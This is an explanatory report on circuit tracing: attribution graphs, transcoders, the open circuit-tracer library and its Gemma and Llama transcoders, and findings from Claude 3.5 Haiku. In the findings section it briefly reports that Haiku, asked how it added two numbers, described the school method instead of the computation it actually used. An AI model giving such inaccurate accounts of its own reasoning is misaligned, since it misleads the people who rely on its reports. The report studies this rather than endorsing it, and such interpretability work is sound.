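# Open-source circuit tracing with transcoders on Gemma 2 2B and small Llama models

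## What is circuit tracing, and what had it shown in Claude?

Circuit tracing is a method for finding the internal steps a language model takes to choose its next word. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows run from the words of a prompt, through concepts active inside the model, to the word the model outputs. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. In May 2025, two researchers on Anthropic's Fellows programme released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that draws these graphs for models whose weights anyone can download, starting with Google's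 Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. People outside Anthropic could use it to check how much of what the company had reported in Claude also holds in those models.

### Inside a transformer

Claude, Gemma and Llama are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. For each token position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones; the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its own output to it, so that after layer $\ell$, in the notation of the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the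 vector is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. (The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step.) Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Circuit tracing depends on its being a sum: whatever a late layer receives is the token's starting vector plus a series of contributions from earlier layers, and one can ask how large each contribution was.

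An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number. Working out what each neuron stands for had some success in vision models but mostly fails in language models, because their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so every neuron takes part in many concepts. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the open library, adds that in practice neurons are non-zero so often that it is hard to tell when one is really active.

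### Features, and the networks that find them

Researchers therefore look for directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given text) instead of single neurons. A feature is such a direction, active on few inputs and ideally standing for one concept. To find features, researchers train a second, auxiliary network on the activations of the finished model. It takes a vector $h$ from the model and computes

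$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ measures how active one feature is, and the function $f$ keeps these values from going below zero. The network is trained to make its output $\tilde h'$ match a target vector in the model while keeping only a few entries of $z$ non-zero at a time. The average number of features active on a token is the network's L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. Features far outnumber the entries of $h$, often by 32 to one or more according to Hanna and colleagues, which leaves room for each concept to have its own feature.

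Researchers don't specify which concepts the auxiliary network should learn, and its features come without names. To label a feature, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the feature is most active and works out what they have in common. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found that it was also active in passages with no visible sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year of publication, 1995. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. Another was a table of astronomical measurements, where the feature was active just before the number 45. A period had begun at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes; adding 39 to 6 gives 45.

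Labels of this kind are guesses and can be wrong. Judging by the passages alone, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the same "6 plus 9" feature stood for any sum ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could plot the feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete check exists for a feature that seems to concern, say, refusal.

Auxiliary networks differ in what they have to imitate. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds the same activations that it reads. Its features list the concepts present at one place in the model, but between that place and the next the original neurons are still at work, so the list does not explain how some concepts give rise to others. A transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, which means that it can take the MLP's place. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), features write only to the output of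 their own layer's MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ is the reconstructed MLP output there, then, leaving out constant terms,

$$\text{PLT:}\;\; \hat y^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,a^{\ell} \qquad\qquad \text{CLT:}\;\; \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

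Anthropic used CLTs for its work on Claude. When a model strengthens the same concept over several consecutive layers, PLTs tend to show a chain of near-identical features, while a CLT can show a single feature. But CLTs are larger, needing $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices for a model with $L$ layers, compared with $L$ for PLTs.

### Reading an attribution graph

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, and an attribution graph describes how information flows through it on a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on them, and the most likely next tokens. It also has error nodes, which represent the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. These affect other nodes but can't be interpreted. The weight of an edge is the amount one node adds to another directly, without passing through a third. The graph takes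 the model's attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, it typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A person still has to read the remaining graph, which often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

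In their worked example, a small 18-layer model completes an invented acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continues with "DAG". A reader of the graph starts from that output and follows the strongest edges backwards. Features in the late layers, near the output, promote particular tokens, and researchers label these "say DAG" or "say DA_". Features near the input respond to particular words. In between, paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right initial in the right position. Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different spellings and contexts. Since only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, the researchers merged the three into a supernode, a group of features they judge to play the same role. The simple diagrams in both Anthropic papers, with half a dozen boxes and a few arrows,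 show supernodes.

Such a diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer by other means. To test it, the researcher intervenes on the original model by setting the features of one supernode to a chosen value, often the negative of their normal one, and checks whether the later features and the output change as expected from the edges. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features. Lindsey and colleagues report that, where the method works, a practised reader can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, though validation takes longer.

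The result still concerns one prompt. In an August 2025 report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare attribution graphs to "execution traces", because a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general.

### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Six findings from the Anthropic papers matter most for the later work on small models.

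Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features lead to Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to produce Austin. A shortcut also leads directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

Haiku also shares features between languages. When it gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it uses largely the same features for smallness and for opposites. Separate features track the language of the prompt and select the word. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages.

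In a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", features for the rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. In 25 sampled poems, injecting features for another word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

When a user asks Haiku a question, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. Haiku therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport.

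Features for specific dangers, such as backdoors in software, feed into features for harmful requests, which respond to many kinds of harm and lead to refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the model learns about the separate dangers from ordinary text and that later training connects them, because the dictionaries they had trained on ordinary text alone contained very few refusal features.

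To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the size of the sum along one path, works out the last digit along another, and combines the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

### How far the Claude results reach

The CLT behind these findings had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. A CLT for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5% with a third as many features, so the extra features did not make up for the larger model being harder to reconstruct. Even with this smaller error, when Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the CLT, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. They had removed the easiest cases from the test set. In an attribution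 graph, error nodes supply what the CLT misses, so the output matches the original model's exactly, but the part they supply remains unexplained.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this is hard to quantify precisely, and the figure is best taken as an experienced team's impression of its own work, not a measured success rate. The published cases are all drawn from the successes. The researchers present them as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and concede that they are a biased sample. They also say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

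If Anthropic's researchers found nothing satisfying for roughly three in four prompts on Haiku, a Gemma or Llama graph that shows no sign of a mechanism is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. The same figure limits what one can conclude about Claude, because a mechanism found on a few prompts may be absent on others.

The interventions support the findings less firmly than a short summary suggests. To get a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their natural strength. The experiments with unknown names also needed high values, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues think this suggests that the features they identified in that case are only part of the mechanism.

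Outsiders cannot settle these doubts by testing Claude itself, because Haiku is closed-source (*ADAG*, 2026) and its CLT is closed as well. Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs, the code for the viewing interface, and guidance on training CLTs. Anyone can inspect the features in the Dallas graph, but only Anthropic can trace a new prompt through Haiku or suppress a feature in it. Independent researchers who wanted to repeat the experiments had to use other models, with transcoders trained for those models.

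## What was released, by whom, and for which models?

Anthropic announced circuit-tracer on 29 May 2025, two months after the Claude papers. Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as Anthropic Fellows. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) names Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, the first authors of the two Claude papers, as their mentors. Decode Research provided the browser interface. The group also runs Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up the features of open models. Johnny Lin leads Neuronpedia, and Curt Tigges directs the group's scientific work.

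Ameisen and Lindsey also co-wrote the paper that describes the library. Anyone who uses circuit-tracer to check the Claude results is therefore using the same algorithm as Anthropic, in a version that members of the Claude team helped make. Outsiders can choose their own models and prompts, but any blind spots in the method will also affect their results.

### The first release

When Hanna and Piotrowski began, nobody had published code for Anthropic's method of building attribution graphs. Hanna and colleagues knew of many libraries for training SAEs and similar networks but only one, feature-circuits, that could connect the features into a circuit. Earlier tools of this kind also required the user to assemble a dataset of examples and define a measure of the behaviour under study, whereas circuit-tracer needs only a single prompt. The library computes the graph, displays it for annotation,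 and lets the user intervene on the model to test the result.

The circuit-tracer library does not train transcoders. Hanna and colleagues left training out because other libraries already did it and because it is expensive. The library can therefore trace a model only if someone has already trained a transcoder for each of its MLPs. In May 2025, it came with complete sets of transcoders for two models.

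For Gemma 2 2B, Google DeepMind had published PLTs in 2024 as part of Gemma Scope, a large open collection of SAEs and transcoders. Gemma Scope has several transcoders per layer, at different L0 values, and the library's first README, by Hanna and colleagues, specifies the one with the lowest L0 for each layer. This keeps graphs small, though a sparser transcoder usually reproduces its MLP less accurately. For Llama 3.2 1B, the library's developers trained a new set of PLTs.

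In its announcement, Anthropic said the team had already used the tools to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in the two models. It also pointed readers to other graphs, not yet analysed, that they could start from in their own work. The browser version was more limited than the library. Johnny Lin wrote two weeks later that it could draw new graphs only for Gemma 2 2B and that users had to write code to intervene on a feature.

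From the start, Neuronpedia also accepted graphs made elsewhere. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives two examples: one from the interpretability company Goodfire, of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 Small, and one from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, of a four-layer research model. Neuronpedia put Anthropic's published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same viewer, so readers can inspect them alongside the Gemma graphs.

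### August 2025: cross-layer transcoders and a joint report

The first release could not be used to study the small models the way Anthropic had studied Haiku, because Anthropic had used CLTs and the open transcoder sets were PLTs. According to the release notes in the library's official repository, Decode Research's *Releases*, version 0.2.0 came out on 5 August 2025. It added support for CLTs and saved memory by loading only the parts of a transcoder's decoder that a given graph uses. It also made it easier to generate longer text while holding a feature at a chosen value, whereas a plain intervention shows only the effect on the next token.

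A day later, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia's users could now steer features and supernodes in the browser, including features missing from their prompt's graph. They could also generate graphs for Qwen3 4B, an Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At first, Neuronpedia capped prompts for that model at 64 tokens and did not offer steering for it.

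The same post introduced *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. According to Lin, four teams had divided the work of training and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder. The report also collects early findings from open models. In places it misnames Llama 3.2 1B, the smaller of the library's two original models, as "Llama-3.1-1B", though its appendix uses the correct name.

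Lindsey and colleagues report that two of the five organisations had written their own code. EleutherAI built Attribute, a separate library for attribution graphs that works with CLTs, and Goodfire wrote an implementation for internal use. Comparing results from either with those from circuit-tracer offers a partial check, since a programming error in one library need not occur in another. Both follow Anthropic's method, so the comparison would not reveal a flaw in the method itself.

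EleutherAI also released clt-training, a library for training CLTs on modest hardware. According to the joint report, one obstacle is storage. Researchers normally collect and shuffle a model's activations before training a transcoder. For a billion tokens of text, the activations from all layers of the Llama model would fill more than 130 terabytes, so most groups keep a much smaller store and refill it during training. Researchers also have to train all layers of a CLT together, whereas they can train PLTs a few layers at a time. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so its CLT needs 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for a set of PLTs. With larger models, training soon requires more than a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs).

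These costs explain why so few transcoder sets exist. Most people who trace circuits in the two small models use transcoders that someone else trained, so a flaw in one set can affect many studies.

### The open transcoders for the two models

The table lists the sets that anyone can download. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are choices for the function $f$ that turns the encoder's output into feature activations. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. JumpReLU also removes positive values below a threshold, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. A skip transcoder is a PLT with a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to the output. A dash means the publisher gives no information.

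| Model | Type | Activation function | Features per layer | Features in total | Trainer | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PLT | JumpReLU | 16k | 426k | Google DeepMind | 2024 |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | ReLU | 16k | 426k | Hanna, Piotrowski and co-authors | August 2025 |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | ReLU | 98k | 2.5M | Hanna, Piotrowski and co-authors | August 2025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PLT | ReLU | – | – | Hanna, Piotrowski and co-authors | May 2025 |
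| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | ReLU | 33k | 524k | Hanna, Piotrowski and co-authors | August 2025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip PLT | – | 131k in the set's name | – | EleutherAI | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip PLT | – | – | – | EleutherAI | about June 2025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PLT | – | – | – | EleutherAI | – |

Publishers usually give either the number of features per layer or the total, and multiplying or dividing by the number of layers gives the other. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Llama 3.2 1B has 16. For the larger Gemma CLT, the library's README lists 2.5 million features in total, and Hanna and Piotrowski list 98,000 per layer in *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, the set's Neuronpedia page. The files in Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* have 16,000 features per layer, and their licence allows reuse with attribution.

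Google DeepMind's PLTs and the smaller Gemma CLT have the same number of features, which helps when comparing the two designs. But they also differ in activation function and in who trained them, so a difference between their graphs may not come from the cross-layer connections. To avoid this problem, the joint report compares matched sets trained for that purpose.

All the open sets are small compared with Anthropic's. The CLT for Haiku had about twelve times as many features as the larger Gemma CLT and about seventy times as many as the smaller one. Haiku is presumably a much larger model with more concepts to represent (Anthropic has not published its size), so these ratios do not directly measure a difference in quality. However, concepts that have their own features in the Haiku graphs may share a feature in the Gemma graphs.

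The Gemma transcoder sets were trained to imitate the MLPs of the base model, but the library includes a notebook that applies them to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. This mismatch matters most for behaviour learned during instruction tuning, such as refusing a request.

EleutherAI's three sets are harder to assess. Neither *skip-transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B-131k* nor *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-transcoder-no-skip-sp20* has a model card, the page where a publisher normally explains how it trained a network. A user would have to measure their sparsity and error before relying on them.

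### The library since November 2025

Hanna and Piotrowski presented circuit-tracer at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, in November 2025. By then they and their co-authors had trained PLTs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the library could trace models of that size. The largest model in earlier open-source work on feature circuits had 2 billion parameters.

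Most changes in 2026 have let users trace more models. circuit-tracer originally relied on the TransformerLens library to read and alter a model's activations, but TransformerLens supports only models that its developers have added. Version 0.3.0, released on 8 January 2026, added NNsight as an alternative. NNsight works with language models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, once the user has specified where the relevant parts of a new model are. It is slower, and tracing still requires transcoders. Version 0.3.0 also added support for Google DeepMind's new Gemma 3 transcoders, and by the end of January Neuronpedia could trace Gemma 3 too (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). Version 0.3.1, released on 14 January, corrected the error nodes in graphs made with skip transcoders, including those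 for Llama 3.2 1B.

The library officially became part of Decode Research in February. Version 0.4.0, released on February 23, added a feature by an outside contributor that lets users choose what a graph traces. Earlier graphs traced the most likely next tokens. Users can now trace any token they name, or a direction such as the difference between two tokens, which lets them investigate why the model gave one token a higher probability than the other.

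Version 0.5.0, released on 18 April 2026, added support for TopK transcoders. The immediate reason was a set that researchers at Meta had trained for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. That same month, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) reported in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could draw a new kind of graph, developed by the research group OpenMOSS, that also breaks attention into features. These graphs can help explain the attention patterns themselves. Neuronpedia offers them for Qwen3 1.7B.

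Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B gained little from this expansion. The README of the 0.5.0 package lists the same transcoders for them that Hanna and colleagues listed in November 2025. The package warrants some care because its record on PyPI, the public index of Python software, shows that the 0.5.0 upload came from a fork (a copy of the code under another user's account) rather than from Decode Research's official GitHub repository.

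### What a user needs

The easiest way to trace a circuit is on Neuronpedia, which needs only a browser. The user types a prompt, gets a graph within seconds, and can then group features into supernodes and share the result as a link. Researchers can also request graphs from a program, up to a usage limit that Neuronpedia raises for some of them. The site can generate new graphs for Gemma 2 2B but not for Llama 3.2 1B. To trace Llama 3.2 1B, a user has to run the library and can then upload the graph.

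Neuronpedia also labels features automatically, which the library does not. A language model generates a description from the passages on which a feature is most active. These descriptions are guesses, which users can check against the passages before building supernodes from them. Lin's team changed the procedure for the June 2025 launch because the old one tended to describe the words a feature responds to and miss the word it predicts. For example, the old procedure labelled one Gemma feature "citation numbers". The new one also uses the tokens that follow, which were all the digit 8, and it labelled the feature "say 8". The team ran the new procedure on Gemma's last ten layers (16 to 25). Lin warns that it may miss patterns that extend over longer stretches of text, though the team had not found a case.

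Google Colab runs Python notebooks on Google's computers. Its free tier provides a T4 GPU with 15 GB of memory, enough to trace Gemma 2 2B, view the graph and intervene on features. The notebook for Llama 3.2 1B does not run there, although Llama is the smaller model. Hanna and colleagues say that Colab users have only Gemma because memory is limited, and they note that a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself.

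People must install the library on their own machine to use all its functions. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. As of their November 2025 paper, the model had to fit on a single GPU, and the library could not use the graphics hardware in Apple computers. Long prompts are difficult even on a large GPU, because the number of active features grows with the length of the text and the table of their effects on one another grows faster still. Users therefore often have to limit how many features the library traces. Hanna and colleagues planned to let people without such hardware use the servers of the National Deep Inference Facility, an American research service that hosts open models.

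Neuronpedia's users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the launch. By early August the total was over 7,000, so the pace had dropped sharply. Neuronpedia's posts of January and April 2026 give no newer figure. The total includes graphs that users made out of curiosity. Far fewer have been labelled and tested with interventions, which a graph needs before it can serve as evidence about a model.

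## How does the library build a graph, step by step?

Hanna and colleagues demonstrate circuit-tracer on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The user types one command to load Gemma 2 2B with its transcoders and another to compute the graph. The second command runs Gemma on the prompt, finds the active features, and calculates how much each contributed to later features and to the predicted next token. The user then prunes the graph, labels what remains, and tests the result with interventions.

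### Features and errors

The prompt has nine positions, one for the marker that starts every Gemma input and eight for the tokens that follow. At every layer and position, the library passes the MLP's input vector $h$ to that layer's transcoder. The transcoder computes the feature activations $z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$ and uses them to compute the reconstruction $W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$.

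Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one feature's encoder vector, the direction the feature responds to. Multiplying this row by $h$ and adding the feature's entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$ gives the feature's pre-activation. The function $f$ turns the pre-activation into the activation. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder vector, the vector the feature adds to the MLP's output for each unit of activation.

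Google DeepMind's PLTs for Gemma have 426,000 features, so nine positions give about 3.8 million activations. Only those above zero enter the graph. Each node represents a feature at a position, so a feature active on both "Michael" and "Jordan" gives two nodes.

A CLT uses the same encoding step, but each layer's reconstruction is the sum of contributions from features at that layer and all earlier layers. A feature in Gemma's first layer has 26 decoder vectors, one for each layer, while a feature in the last layer has one.

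If Gemma ran on the reconstructions alone, small errors would grow from layer to layer. The library therefore adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position as a constant, which gives 234 error nodes for this prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues call the result a local replacement model. It matches the original model exactly on this prompt but not on others, where the errors would be different. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point.

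The exact match is not evidence that the transcoders are good. A transcoder that always returned zero would match just as well, because the error nodes would then contain every MLP's entire output. A more useful measure is how much of the final prediction comes from the error nodes, which the library calculates later.

### Why each feature becomes a sum

After transcoders replace the MLPs, two other parts of the model still respond non-linearly to their inputs. One is attention. At each position, an attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, called its attention pattern. It then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The copying is linear because the head multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix, but the weights depend non-linearly on the vectors.

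The other is normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its size before the vector enters a layer. Doubling one contribution to the vector also changes the divisor, which changes the effect of every other contribution.

The library holds attention patterns and divisors at the values they had when Gemma ran on the prompt. Suppose a head at "of" gave "Jordan" a weight of 0.6. Whatever a feature wrote at "Jordan" then reaches "of" through that head multiplied by 0.6 and by the head's matrix, both of which are constants. Every route from one feature to another now consists of multiplications by constants, and the model adds the routes together. The pre-activation $p_t$ of a feature $t$ is therefore a plain sum, leaving out constant terms:

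$$p_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

The sum runs over all nodes $s$ in earlier layers, at the same or earlier positions. The edge from $s$ to $t$ has weight $A_{s\to t}$, the direct effect of $s$ on $t$.

Only the pre-activation is a sum. The function $f$ converts it into the activation, so a feature stays at zero if its total is positive but below its threshold.

Because the patterns are frozen, the graph cannot show why the head looked at "Jordan".

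### One backward pass for each node

Write $d_s$ for the decoder vector of the source feature, $a_s$ for its activation, and $u_t$ for the encoder vector of the target. With PLTs the edge weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; d_s^{\top}\, J_{s\to t}\; u_t$$

The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ describes how a vector changes between the place where $s$ writes and the place where $t$ reads, summed over all paths between them. At each layer, a path either stays at the same position, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by an attention weight and the head's matrix. The frozen divisors enter as constant factors. The edge is large if $s$ is strongly active and the vector it writes, after multiplication by $J_{s\to t}$, points in the direction that $t$ responds to.

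A CLT feature writes at several layers, so its edge adds up the contributions from all of them below the target:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; u_t$$

The library uses backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train neural networks, because the number of paths multiplies with every layer and listing them one by one would be impractical. A backward pass starts at one point in the model and calculates how sensitive that point is to every earlier value.

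To find all the edges into feature $t$, the library inserts $u_t$ as a gradient at the point where $t$ reads, then runs one backward pass. It blocks the gradient at the transcoder features so that no effect passes through a third feature. At each earlier location, the pass produces a vector that gives how much an addition there would raise $t$'s pre-activation. To get each edge's weight, the library takes the dot product of that vector with what the source wrote: $a_s d_s$ for a feature, the error itself for an error node, or the token's starting vector for an input node.

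For an output token such as "basketball", the library starts with the token's unembedding vector, which the model uses to compute the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). The library then subtracts the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The edge therefore measures how much a node raises the logit of "basketball" relative to that of an average token. Without the subtraction, a feature that raised all logits equally would seem important, although it would leave the probabilities unchanged.

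Earlier methods for finding feature circuits switched off one feature at a time and reran the model, which took one forward pass per active feature. Faster methods estimated the effects from gradients, but less accurately. Hanna and colleagues point out that the transcoder method gives exact direct effects. These are exact only for the local replacement model, because changing a feature in Gemma itself would also change the attention patterns and normalization divisors.

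### Fitting the method on a small GPU

Decoders take up most of a CLT's memory. The larger Gemma CLT has 2.5 million encoder vectors, one for each feature, but about 34 million decoder vectors.

The library needs all the encoder vectors to find out which features are active, but it needs decoder vectors only for the active ones. A prompt with 5,000 active feature nodes would use at most 130,000 decoder vectors, less than half a percent of the total. The library therefore leaves the decoders on disk by default and loads them to the GPU only when a calculation needs them. The files must be in the SafeTensors format, which lets a program read part of a file without loading the rest. The library's README, by Hanna and colleagues, describes a tool that converts other files and stores a local copy.

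With the decoders on disk, Gemma and its transcoders need about as much GPU memory as Gemma alone. Users can also move parts of the model to ordinary memory or to disk during the calculation. Both measures slow the calculation, since reading from disk takes time. With a larger GPU, users can keep more of the data on the GPU and process more nodes at once (the default is 256 backward passes in a batch).

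### Choosing the outputs to explain

Gemma assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but the library traces only the most likely ones. By default, it takes tokens from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to 0.95 or it has ten tokens. If "basketball" had a probability of 0.80, "football" 0.10 and "baseball" 0.06, the graph would have three output nodes. For a prompt with many plausible continuations, it would have ten, which might cover only half of the probability. Hanna and Ameisen report that in their work on Qwen3 models, the total usually reached 0.95 before the library had taken ten tokens.

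In the steps that follow, the library weights each output node by its probability. A graph for the Jordan prompt therefore mostly explains the top answer, but it also includes features that promote other sports.

### From edges to influence

An edge shows only a direct effect. A feature for "Michael Jordan" might have little direct effect on the output but still matter a great deal because it activates features for basketball. To measure importance, the library has to count indirect effects too.

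It first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value, then divides the weights into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. The result is a matrix $A$ whose entries give the share of each target's input that comes from each source. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. The matrix $A^2$ holds the combined strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix:

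$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Edges only run forwards through the model, so no path can be longer than the number of nodes, and the sum has finitely many nonzero terms. The right-hand side gives the same result in one calculation. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of $B$. If there are several output nodes, its influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the outputs' probabilities.

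A hypothetical graph with one output illustrates the arithmetic. The output receives 3 from feature B and 1 from an error node. Feature B receives 2 from feature A, 1 from the input and 1 from another error node. Feature A receives only from the input.

After normalisation, B supplies 0.75 of the input to the output, and the error node supplies 0.25. A supplies 0.5 of B's input, while the input token and the second error node supply 0.25 each. All of A's input comes from the token.

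| Node | Strength of its paths to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Feature A | 0.5 × 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Input token | (1 × 0.5 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.75) | 0.5625 |
| Error node into B | 0.25 × 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Error node into the output | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One can also read these numbers as probabilities. If a walk starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing each step at random in proportion to the shares, it passes through A with probability 0.375 and ends at the input token with probability 0.5625.

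In this graph, A's influence also predicts how much the output falls if a researcher switches A off. B's total input falls from 4 to 2. If B's activation is proportional to its input, B then contributes 1.5 to the output instead of 3, and the output's total falls from 4 to 2.5, a 37.5% loss that equals A's influence.

The match is this close only because every edge is positive and B has no threshold. Real graphs also have negative edges, and taking absolute values hides their sign. A feature that raised "basketball" through one path and lowered it equally through another would have high influence but no net effect. Influence therefore measures how much a node is involved, and a reader has to check the signed edges to see whether the node promotes or suppresses the answer.

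Ameisen and colleagues tested how well influence predicts real effects. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the change better than the direct edge to the output did, and both did better than the feature's activation. For pairs of features, they compared the influence of one on the other with the effect of switching the first one off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely. Influence is therefore a reasonable guide to which features to examine, though many individual predictions will be inaccurate.

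The library also saves work by using influence to choose which features to trace. By default it traces at most 7,500 feature nodes, since a table of the effects among that many features already has about 56 million entries. It needs some edges before it can rank the features, so it first computes the edges into the outputs and estimates influence from those. It then traces the most influential features, updating the ranking as it goes. Hanna and Ameisen report that building a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

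### Two scores for a whole graph

The replacement score measures how much of the output the graph traces back to the prompt. It is the influence of the input tokens divided by the combined influence of the tokens and error nodes. In the invented graph, the tokens have an influence of 0.5625 and the error nodes have 0.1875 + 0.25 = 0.4375, so the score is 0.5625. Features do not appear in the formula because they pass on influence from elsewhere, and every backward path ends at a token or an error node.

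The completeness score is more lenient than the replacement score. For each node, it takes the share of the input that comes from tokens and features instead of error nodes. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. In the invented graph, the share is 0.75 for the output, 0.75 for B and 1 for A, so the average is at least 0.75, well above the replacement score.

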